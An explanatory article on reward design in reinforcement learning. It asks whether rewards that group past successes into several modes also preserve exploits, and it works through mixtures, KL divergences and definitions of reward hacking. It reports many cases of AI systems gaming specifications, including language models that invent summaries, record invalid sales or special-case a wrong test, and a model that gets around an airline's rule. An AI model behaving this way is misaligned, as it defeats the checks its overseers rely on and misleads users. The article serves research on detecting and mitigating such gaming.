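# Do rewards that recognise several kinds of success also preserve exploits?

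## Several ways to succeed, and rewards built from past successes

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The reward is often just pass or fail, so a near miss gets the same zero as an attempt that made no progress. Some methods therefore score a failed attempt by how closely it resembles successful ones. Since many tasks have more than one good solution, such a method may sort past successes into separate groups instead of blending them into one ideal. However, the past successes can also include exploits, meaning behaviour that passes the check without doing the task.

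In one task from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks used to test robot control models, a robot has to put a can of alphabet soup and a box of cream cheese into a basket. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, trained a robot model on LIBERO with a reward that groups successes. The task has two obvious good solutions, soup first or cream cheese first. Suppose we add an invented detail, a scale under the basket that counts an attempt as a success once the load reaches the combined weight of the two items. A robot can then pass by leaning its gripper on the rim of the empty basket. Suppose also that 100 attempts have passed, 60 of them soup first, 30 cream cheese first and 10 leaning. The three behaviours look quite different on video, so a program that sorts the recordings by resemblance would probably find three groups. Does keeping those groups apart protect the cream-cheese-first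 solution, the leaning, or both?

### Policies, checkers and exploits

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it observes. In current systems, it is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a trajectory as the sequence of states, actions and rewards that an agent goes through. One attempt at the basket task is one trajectory. Because the policy is probabilistic, the agent can put the soup in first on one attempt and the cream cheese first on the next. For a language model, the trajectory is the answer, word by word.

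The checker is the program, model or person that labels an attempt a success or a failure. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 checkers for robots. LIBERO's checker is what they call a goal predicate, a true-or-false test on the simulator's record of where the objects are. Some training methods use the result of that test as their only reward. The test ignores how the robot got the objects there, and Wan and colleagues point out that a run can satisfy it exactly and still fail the task. *PermVLA* (2026) contains a mild case, from a simulated task of placing a pot on a stove. Two policies satisfied the official test when the limit of 520 actions ran out, although one had left the pot on its side.

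The accepted set contains every attempt that the checker labels a success, rightly or wrongly. In the basket example, 10 of the 100 attempts in the set are exploits, so the exploit share is 10 per cent.

A run can pass without succeeding because training uses a proxy reward in place of the true reward, which is the score the designer would give with full knowledge. A leaning run has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the proxy as a lossy compression of the true objective. In their example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive identical scores, though they are very different behaviours. Similarly, all 100 accepted basket runs score 1, including the ten that left the basket empty, so the score can't be used to identify those ten.

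Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that fits the letter of a task but violates its purpose. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and so hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. They also stress that the same optimisation produces real discoveries. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line of the board that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Onlookers suspected an operator's mistake, but the move helped to win the game, and strong players have since adopted the idea. An unusual but legitimate solution can therefore look as odd at first as an exploit.

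### Modes, mixtures and divergence

A mode is a distinct cluster of similar solutions, such as all the soup-first runs. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) defines modes exactly for robots that learn from expert demonstrations. In a given situation, the expert's possible actions fall into a finite number of sets with a gap greater than zero between any two, and each set is one mode. The definition assumes that every mode is valid, which is reasonable when an expert supplied the examples, but an accepted set may include invalid ones. Grouping the 100 basket runs in the same way gives three modes, whereas an expert's demonstrations would have given two.

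A distribution with several modes, or peaks, is multimodal, and the basket problem is multimodal in this sense. In AI, the word more commonly has an unrelated meaning, describing a model that handles text together with images or sound. Wang and colleagues use it this way when they discuss reward hacking in multimodal models. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in both senses. It mentions multimodal reward landscapes, which have several peaks, and introduces a multimodal benchmark, which includes images.

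A mixture model is a probability distribution made by adding several simpler ones, each with a weight. For the accepted basket runs it would be

p = 0.6 × p(soup first) + 0.3 × p(cream cheese first) + 0.1 × p(leaning),

where each component describes how runs of that sort vary among themselves. The weights record how often each behaviour turned up. They carry no judgement of its worth.

Researchers mostly compare two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two agree, and it changes when P and Q are swapped. Suppose the target is the accepted set, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy always does soup first, which has the 0.6 share. Reverse KL, where P is the policy and Q is the target, is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Forward KL, where P is the target and Q is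 the policy, is infinite because the policy never does some things that the target includes. Forward KL therefore pushes a policy to cover every mode, while reverse KL lets it settle on one with a finite penalty. Covering every mode is not always better in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL to the starting model worked better on mathematics problems, probably because forward KL kept the model's output more random than was useful.

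Unfortunately, the forward KL from the accepted set is also infinite for a policy that drops only the leaning and keeps both good orders in their two-to-one proportion. By this measure, a policy that has dropped the exploit is as far from the target as one that has dropped a good solution.

### Three things called a reference

Papers on these methods use the word "reference" for three different objects, and an exploit enters each of them by a different route.

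The reward reference is the set of examples with which a reward compares new behaviour. Fei and colleagues define theirs as the recordings of all trajectories in the current training batch that the environment marked as successes. Every success gets a reward of 1. A failure gets a reward between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the failure is to the nearest group of successes. They group successes for a reason similar to the one in the basket example. A robot may place object A before object B or the other way round, and a failed attempt should be compared with the strategy it most resembles. A reward reference that keeps several modes separate in this way is a multimodal reference. Any exploit that passes the checker enters the reference.

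KL-regularised training maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from a reference policy, usually the model from which training starts. A larger β makes the penalty stricter. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives a standard reason for using the penalty in language models: it helps to stop drift towards text that scores highly but reads badly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reference policy as an anchor to the pretrained model's behaviour, but no checker has sorted that behaviour into successes and failures. If the starting model hardly ever leans on baskets, the penalty discourages leaning, but it also discourages putting cream cheese first if the starting model rarely did that.

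A target distribution assigns a probability to each possible trajectory, and training moves the policy towards those probabilities. Li and colleagues sample a group of attempts at the same problem and give each one a target probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward and α controls how sharply the target favours the best attempts. Two attempts with equal reward therefore have equal target probability, even if one relies on an exploit and the other is honest. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses exp(βr) multiplied by the attempt's probability under the reference policy, where β weights the reward, so its target also depends on the starting model. *GFlowRL* (2026) still uses distribution matching but changes how training estimates the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

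| Object | What it holds | What training does with it | Where it is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward reference | Examples, usually attempts that passed the checker | Scores new attempts against them | Rewards for closeness to the nearest group of successes; reward functions learned from ranked examples |
| Reference policy | The model before training | Subtracts a penalty for departing from it | KL-regularised training, alone or combined with either of the others |
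| Target distribution | A probability for every trajectory | Moves the policy towards it | Imitation of demonstrations; methods that match a reward distribution |

Imitation belongs in the last row because, as Datres and colleagues note, the usual way of fitting a policy to demonstrations amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence between the demonstrations and the policy. Many methods combine two of these objects. Fei and colleagues use a reward reference and a KL penalty towards a reference policy, and Li and colleagues combine a target distribution with the same kind of penalty. The distinction matters for removing an exploit, because deleting the ten leaning runs from the reward reference doesn't change the reference policy, nor does it change the target distribution unless someone also corrects the reward that those runs receive.

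### Two opposed expectations

A single reference can be expected to penalise legitimate variety. Suppose that the reward reference holds only soup-first runs. A robot that reaches for the cream cheese departs from the reference with its first movement. If it places the cream cheese neatly and then drops the soup, it may score lower than a robot that went for the soup and achieved less. Over thousands of attempts, that difference pushes the policy towards one order for reasons unrelated to the task. Averaging the two orders is worse, because the average of a path to the can and a path to the box leads to the empty table between them. Datres and colleagues describe the same failure in the control of robot arms. Several settings of the joints can bring the hand to one point, but their average may not reach it. Keeping just one avoids this but discards alternatives that the arm may need when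 an obstacle blocks the usual way. The most ambitious version of the argument is that rewarding resemblance to past successes penalises discovery, as a reward for resembling professional Go would have marked down AlphaGo's move on the fifth line.

Experiments with language models suggest that losing variety can reduce accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a group of trajectories that training reinforces or suppresses together. They found that training on checker rewards concentrated the model on fewer strategies and that accuracy later fell abruptly. This happened in two model families and under five training recipes, two of which penalised divergence from a reference. Their own method, which prompts for different strategies and keeps any one from dominating, beat strong alternatives by as much as 13.4 percentage points. Zhu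 and colleagues match a reward distribution instead of maximising reward, and report an average gain of 10 per cent on mathematics benchmarks over GRPO, a widely used reward-maximising algorithm.

This support is indirect, because the models in those experiments lost their variety through reward maximisation, and no reward reference with a single ideal was involved. The harm from using a single reference also varies with the task. Datres and colleagues found few situations with several distinct expert actions in standard robot simulation benchmarks, and policies that predict one answer remained competitive there. A single reference may do little harm on such benchmarks and a lot on the basket.

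The opposite expectation is that a reference built from whatever passed the check makes exploits part of the standard. The checker alone determines which runs are accepted, so the reference inherits every flaw in the checker. Grouping then protects the exploit. Ten leaning runs among 100 would hardly shift an overall average, but as a group they have their own centre, and the nearest-group rule does not penalise a group for being small. Training also tends to find such flaws. Wan and colleagues observe that when a checker is used only to select among existing recordings, those recordings were produced without knowledge of its scores, and its errors tend to average out. When it is used as a training reward, training searches for high scores, and one rare region of wrong scores can be enough to make the checker useless. They add that experiments have so far shown this pattern with language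 models but not with robot policies, so for robots the expectation is still a well-grounded prediction.

Leaning runs that pass the check already get full reward from the scale, so the choice of reference matters only for runs that fail. Suppose a robot presses on the rim too lightly and fails the check. Compared with a soup-first reference, its run scores low because it resembles nothing there. If the reference has three groups, the run is close to the leaning group and earns partial credit. That credit grows as the run gets closer to a proper lean, so training can move the robot gradually towards the exploit. The same rule gives partial credit to a robot that places the cream cheese but drops the soup, and a similarity score can't separate the two cases. Separating them takes information that the scale doesn't give, such as footage from a camera above the basket or the judgement of a person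 who watches the ten recordings.

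## How exploits come to be counted as successes

The leaning robot passes because the scale measures weight, which is only a proxy for what the designer wants. Now suppose the designer replaces the scale with a correct test of whether both items are in the basket, but a bug in the simulator lets the robot push the can through the basket's side. The robot again passes in a way nobody intended, even though the reward is now correct. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, make the same distinction between exploits that occur because the reward measures the wrong thing and those that occur because the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint the designer took for granted. Fixing the first kind generally means rewriting the reward, while the second requires repairing the environment or adding an explicit rule.

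They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. A Google DeepMind blog post (2020) likewise treats the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task. The division still matters because correcting the final test would not keep every exploit out of the accepted set.

### Rewards that score the wrong thing

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each turn to hit them as they came back. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way round the track and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Someone who saw only the score,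 without watching the game, could have concluded that the agent raced better than people.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier. Its designers rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shields. The shields of one race, the Protoss, grow back, so the agents learned to leave a Protoss enemy alive, let its shields recover and then damage them again. The agents did real damage each time and were rewarded for it, but the designers wanted them to win battles.

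Exploits can also be counted as successes when a person, rather than a formula, judges the result. In an experiment with a simulated robot hand, people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

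A check can also work in every situation its author thought of and still count an exploit as a success. In one research task set in the dungeon game NetHack, an agent must find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The check tests whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent. One team's agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, though earlier methods had often failed. The team examined the runs and found that the agent had stayed on the first level, hunting for a monster called the yellow mold. Eating one causes hallucinations that change the appearance of every monster on the screen at each step, and eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The team could have fixed this by changing the check or by removing hallucinations from the game, so the boundary between a flaw in the check and a flaw in the game is fuzzy.

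### Environments with bugs or missing constraints

In other experiments on the StarCraft battles, the researchers dropped the reward for damage. The score rose, and they thought their agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents ran out of the area in which the simulator gave them control. The game's built-in AI then took over the soldiers and fought fairly well. Winning was the right thing to reward and the handover was at fault, so the researchers changed how the simulator treated the boundary. Dharna and colleagues remark that they would have classified the case under flawed rewards if the researchers had penalised the handover instead.

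The missing constraint can be physical. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They withheld capacitors, the components that normally set the frequency. Their score rewarded producing any signal, being close to the target frequency, and staying steady over two-millisecond samples. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell had not ruled out signals from outside the circuit, because they had not imagined that these would matter.

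In all these cases the score looked fine, and people caught the exploit by looking at something else, such as the dungeon runs or the oscilloscope trace. The cases show how varied exploits are. But a collection of anecdotes includes only exploits that someone caught, so it can't show how common exploits are or how many go unnoticed.

### Unexpected solutions that people defended

Some results that looked like exploits turned out to be discoveries. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory parts and reported any that entangled photons in a particular way. He gave it two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons with three possible shared states, and expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. The program found an experiment with ten, which a bug in the simulator could plausibly have explained. After several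 days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Krenn worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, in which it is undetermined which crystal emitted the photons. That indeterminacy supplied the extra dimension. The result revealed a link between quantum optics and graph theory, and several laboratories have since observed effects predicted from that link.

Opinion was divided over a neural network that controlled a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had thought impossible, but it did so by using coils intended for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again. The team removed the network's access to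 those coils and retrained it successfully.

Another disputed case concerns a simulated humanoid. The usual version of the task restarts whenever the robot's torso drops too low. One group removed that rule and searched for gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. The robot fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with almost no foot contact. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit. But the group removed the rule on purpose and was looking for unusual gaits, so the glide counts as a success if the task was to find as many ways of moving forward as possible.

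The most debated example comes from τ²-Bench, a benchmark that includes simulated airline bookings. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. The airline doesn't allow this, so the benchmark expects a refusal. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) recounts that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights. In its announcement, Anthropic presented this as an insightful and legitimate solution. It added, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, that in other contexts a clever path around intended constraints could count as reward hacking.

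### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average total that a policy π earns under one reward, and J₂(π) for the total it earns under another. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and has a true value of 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is safe if the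 robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because no choice of rooms then scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

Unhackable proxies are rare. If the robot may also act at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. When two such sums have different weights, some small shift in behaviour nearly always raises one and lowers the other.

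In the basket example, leaning and loading the soup first both earn a proxy reward of 1 when they pass. If they pass equally often, their proxy scores tie, and a tie doesn't meet the definition of hackable. But if leaning always passes and loading the soup first passes nine times in ten, leaning has the higher proxy score (1 against 0.9) and the lower true score (0 against 0.9), so the rewards are hackable.

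A definition that covers almost every proxy can't be used to identify which proxies are reasonable to train on. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare the trained policy with a reference policy (their "base policy"). Laidlaw explained in a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025), that the reference policy represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the reward, or the behaviour from which a reward was learned. Under their definition, the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, which excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025),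 which uses this definition in its proofs, describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

Their traffic simulator provides a clear exploit. A few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. When the cars imitate human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely while everyone behind them waited. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380. Both definitions apply, since speed went up and the commute got far worse than under human-like driving.

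AlphaGo's move on the fifth line was not an exploit, however strange it looked. The program was rewarded for winning, which is also what its designers wanted, so the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies the same way.

The tokamak case is harder to classify because both definitions require knowing the true reward. The controller succeeded if the true reward consists only of stable plasma, but it may have done worse than the one it replaced if the true reward also includes wear on the machine. Under these definitions, the dispute about behaviour becomes a more precise dispute about the true reward, but it is no closer to being settled.

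They also apply to rewards and policies, whereas an accepted set consists of single attempts. Suppose a robot fills the basket properly in 50 of 100 attempts before training. After training, it fills the basket in 81 attempts, leans in nine and fails in ten. The true reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.81, so this is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, although 10 per cent of the accepted attempts are exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a definition that better suits single attempts. An action games the specification if the developers or users did not intend it and the evaluation scores it highly. By this standard the airline booking was not an exploit, because the benchmark marked it as a failure.

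### Three practical tests

Designers usually can't compute the true reward, so they need observable signs. A natural one is the score on a check that wasn't used in training. In NetHack, a second test that read the dungeon level would have exposed the hallucinating agent. But a second check helps only if it uses different evidence. Another judge watching the robot hand through the same camera would probably have been fooled too. In a project that generated programming puzzles, one language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not involve, and the second copied those skills into its labels. The labels became reliable again only after the researchers hid the comments from the second model.

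Even a better check fails once training optimises hard enough against it. In a language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. They did not train on the larger model because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. Extra checks can also reject solutions that should pass. τ²-Bench, which was used to test Claude Opus 4.5, failed a solution that the model's developer considered legitimate.

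Another sign of an exploit is that the behaviour stops working when conditions change. An agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom learned to move so that monsters never completed a shot. Sometimes a fireball began to form and then went out. The real game doesn't have this flaw, so testing the agent there exposes the exploit.

But some exploits are more robust than honest behaviour. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small grid with four patches of dirt, a bin and a robot that can either carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of cells that don't look dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that covered dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor every time and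 delivered nothing, while the honest one averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 deliveries. New layouts didn't affect the exploit's score because the flaw was in the sensor. Someone would have to change the sensor to break the exploit, and they would need some idea of the exploit to know to do that.

Legitimate strategies can also be fragile. Diplodocus, an AI system for the board game Diplomacy, tended to play Germany as a naval power, which left its western border weak. An expert who played against it found this extremely effective, because most players of France did not see a German fleet as a threat and never attacked. The strategy would do badly against players who attacked, but it is within the rules and is not an exploit.

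The designer's own judgement, after seeing the method, comes closest to the true reward, but it goes wrong when the designer's knowledge is incomplete. The judges of the robot hand approved a fake, and Krenn would have thrown away a discovery if he had trusted his first reaction. People with full knowledge may also disagree, as the fusion physicists and the engineers partly did. Anthropic gave two different verdicts on the airline solution, praising it as creative in its announcement but calling it "loophole exploitation" in the model card, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. According to the card, the behaviour disappeared once the policy said explicitly that it was meant to prevent any route to a change, which suggests that the airline's intention had been unclear.

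Human judgement is also slow. A person can easily watch ten recordings of a robot leaning on a basket, but training can produce many thousands of accepted attempts. A sensible approach is to use extra checks and changed conditions to pick out suspicious attempts, then have a person who can see how each was done decide whether they are exploits.

### How often reasoning models do it

Estimating how often exploits occur requires measurement rather than anecdotes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something unintended.

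| Setting | What the model has to do | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers and send each a link for rating the service | Omitting the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file | Inventing a summary for the empty file |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding a tip about a better email assistant more often than a tip about a better Slack assistant |
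| Sales | Record the day's confirmed sales, which fall short of a quota | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding (two settings, easy and hard) | Write a program that passes a set of tests, one of them wrong | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Answer a question after learning that a particular wrong answer will score highly | Choosing that answer |
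| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between a misaligned action with a high reward and an aligned one without | Choosing the misaligned action |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. All three models date from 2025. On average, rates of gaming were highest in the easy coding problems, the sales task and the questions with a revealed score.

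The gaming rate rose in all four pairs of openly available models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The rise averaged 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits with the use of many coding problems in such training. The rise was smallest in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained this way. However, some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models often made too little progress in complicated settings, such as data entry, to cheat there.

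More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models tested for this gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less at high effort in at least one setting.

Instructions reduced exploits unevenly. Telling models to skip any task they could not solve brought the rate of invented summaries below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. Forbidding the specific exploit nearly eliminated invalid sales but changed the coding results much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues caution that developers seldom know every exploit in advance, so such prohibitions would probably be less effective in practice.

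The evaluations tested finished models and did not train any on these settings. But an invented summary passes the data-entry check and an invalid sale fills the quota, so both would enter the accepted set if a developer used those checks as training rewards. Some labels are debatable. For example, one sale labelled invalid has a discount of 21 per cent, but the standard sales instructions only advise the model to avoid discounts above 10 per cent. Still, most settings had at least one model with a low exploit rate, which suggests that the intended behaviour was usually clear enough.

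### Clusters and gradations

Grouping attempts by similarity can isolate an exploit only if the attempts that use it resemble each other more than they resemble honest ones. Circling in a lagoon, eating yellow mold and leaning on a basket seem to meet this condition, since each differs from the intended behaviour almost throughout. Wang and colleagues list other exploits of this kind, such as rewriting the tests meant to check a program. But their survey also covers padding, flattery and showy formatting, which come in degrees. Answers range from concise to bloated, with no gap to make the bloated ones a separate mode. The StarCraft agents that waited for shields to recover could also vary how long they waited.

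A single attempt can also mix honest and exploiting behaviour. Osei proves that in the cleaning grid the gain in the sensor's count always equals the number of patches delivered plus the number covered or still in the robot's hands at the end. A robot that delivers three patches and covers one therefore gains four points, three of them honestly. A program that groups runs by resemblance would probably put this run with the fully honest ones. In the coding settings, a program can also solve the problem correctly and add a special case for the one wrong test, so that nearly all of its text matches an honest solution.

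In the customer-service and email settings, no single attempt reveals the exploit. A model that isn't exploiting the reward may also occasionally omit the rating link, so only a difference in how often the model omits it for friendly and hostile customers is evidence of the exploit. Grouping individual conversations can't detect this difference, however good the measure of similarity.

An exploit may be grouped with honest attempts if the recording leaves out what distinguishes it. A real meeting with the Oracle and a hallucinated one may look much the same on their final screens, although the full runs are very different. Video from the robot hand's original camera would lack the same information that the judges lacked. A separate group does not prove that its attempts are exploits, since honest play such as the German fleet in Diplomacy would probably form one too.

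## Learning several strategies from demonstrations and rankings

Some robots learn without any reward, by imitating recorded demonstrations. If the demonstrators solved the task in several ways, the robot has to represent several ways too. It can also learn any exploit in the recordings.

### A steering example

Suppose 100 people each drive a small vehicle past an obstacle, and we record how many metres to the left (negative) or right (positive) of the obstacle's centre they pass. The obstacle reaches from −0.5 to +0.5, and a lawn that vehicles may not enter starts at +2.5. Sixty people pass on the left at −1, 35 pass on the right at +1, and five cross the lawn at +3. A checker that tests only whether the vehicle got past the obstacle accepts all 100 runs, including the five across the lawn, so the exploit share is 5 per cent.

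The simplest approach is to fit a single Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, to the recorded positions. Its mean is

0.60 × (−1) + 0.35 × (+1) + 0.05 × (+3) = −0.1,

which is inside the obstacle. A vehicle that steers to the mean crashes every time, although none of the drivers did. Drawing positions at random from the curve is only somewhat better. Its standard deviation is about 1.2, so about a third of the draws land in the obstacle.

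A mixture of three narrow Gaussians, one for each route, puts almost no probability on the gap between −1 and +1. The vehicle then avoids the obstacle, but it crosses the lawn in 5 per cent of runs, as often as the drivers did.

A learner could instead keep only the largest mode and always steer to −1. That is safe here, but only because most drivers happened to go left. If 60 of the 100 had crossed the lawn, the same learner would cross it on every run. The learner also loses +1, which it would need if a parked lorry blocked the left side.

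### Fitting the mixture

The density of the mixture is

p(x) = w₁ N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂ N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + w₃ N(x; μ₃, σ₃²),

where N(x; μ, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the three weights add up to one. Nobody tells the program which route each driver took, so it has to work out the groups and their positions together. The usual method is expectation-maximisation, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in general form in 1977. It starts from a guess and repeats two steps.

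1. Expectation: for each recorded position xₙ and each component k, calculate the probability that the component produced the position, rₙₖ = wₖ N(xₙ; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ wⱼ N(xₙ; μⱼ, σⱼ²).
2. Maximisation: treat these probabilities as fractional memberships, so that component k has Nₖ = Σₙ rₙₖ members out of N. Set wₖ to Nₖ/N, μₖ to the members' average position, and σₖ² to their average squared distance from μₖ, counting each position in proportion to rₙₖ.

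Suppose the first guess puts the means at −1.2, 0.8 and 2.7, with equal weights and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each component. The expectation step gives each driver at −1 a 99.8 per cent probability of belonging to the first component, and it assigns the other drivers to their components with similar certainty. After one maximisation step, the means are −1.00, 0.99 and 2.95, and the weights are already 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

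As in the basket mixture, the weights reflect frequency, not approval, because the formulas use only the recorded positions. If one of the lawn drivers submits 20 more recordings, the lawn's weight rises to 25/120, or 0.21, though nobody's opinion of driving on it has changed. Filtering the demonstrations would lower the weight, but someone would first have to decide that the lawn is out of bounds.

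The designer also has to choose the number of components. With two components, the best fit has a narrow one at −1 and a wide one, with its mean at 1.25, that covers both +1 and +3. The exploit no longer has its own component, so a person who inspects the fit sees a left-hand route and a loosely defined right-hand one. About 5 per cent of positions drawn from the mixture now land in the obstacle.

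### Which divergences average and which choose

Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, started from a similar case, a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right of an obstacle. They argued that imitation methods handle the two routes differently because each method minimises a different divergence between the expert's behaviour and the learner's. The divergences all have the form

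D(P, Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the expert's distribution, Q is the learner's, and f is a convex function. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −ln u gives reverse KL.

Behaviour cloning, the usual way of fitting a policy to demonstrations, minimises forward KL. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. This minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. Ke and colleagues link DAgger to total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

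The simplest test has three actions, a, b and c. The expert picks a and b equally often and never picks c. The learner can't copy this because it has only three policies to choose from: always a, always b, or a compromise that picks randomly among all three actions. The table shows the divergences for two versions of the compromise.

| Divergence | Method | Always a | Compromise, c 40% of the time | Compromise, c 80% of the time |
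|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Behaviour cloning | infinite | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Jensen–Shannon | GAIL | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Total variation | DAgger, through an upper bound | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reverse KL | Proposed by Ke and colleagues | 0.69 | infinite | infinite |

Forward KL is lower for the compromise than for a single action, even when the compromise picks c four times out of five and the expert never picks it. Reverse KL is lower for the single action. For the other two divergences, which one is lower depends on how bad the compromise is. DAgger's classification in the table is approximate, because it minimises an upper bound built from forward KL. In a one-step choice like this, it would do the same as behaviour cloning.

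Ke and colleagues recommend reverse KL for tasks in which the dominant mode is desirable. That condition can fail, because the dominant mode may be an exploit. In the steering example, a policy that always takes one route has a reverse KL of 0.51 for −1, 1.05 for +1 and 3.00 for the lawn. This order depends only on how frequent each route is. Ke and colleagues add that the mode a learner settles on also depends on where training starts, so a run that began near the lawn could stay there.

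The evidence on several modes comes from the three-action choice and a grid of nine squares. The larger tests, on simulated robots, used experts with only one mode, and the learner also received some of the true reward. The argument also assumes that the learner can't represent both modes. A more flexible model can match every mode at once, so reverse KL may not select just one.

### How far modern robot policies depend on several modes

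Robotics researchers adopted generative policies partly to escape this restriction. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of actions, so different noise can lead to different routes. Many researchers thought this explained why such policies did so well.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested that explanation on 28 benchmarks. They compared generative policies with regression policies, which predict a single action, using the same network designs for both. The regression policies did about as well on most tasks and fell clearly behind only on a few that demand high precision.

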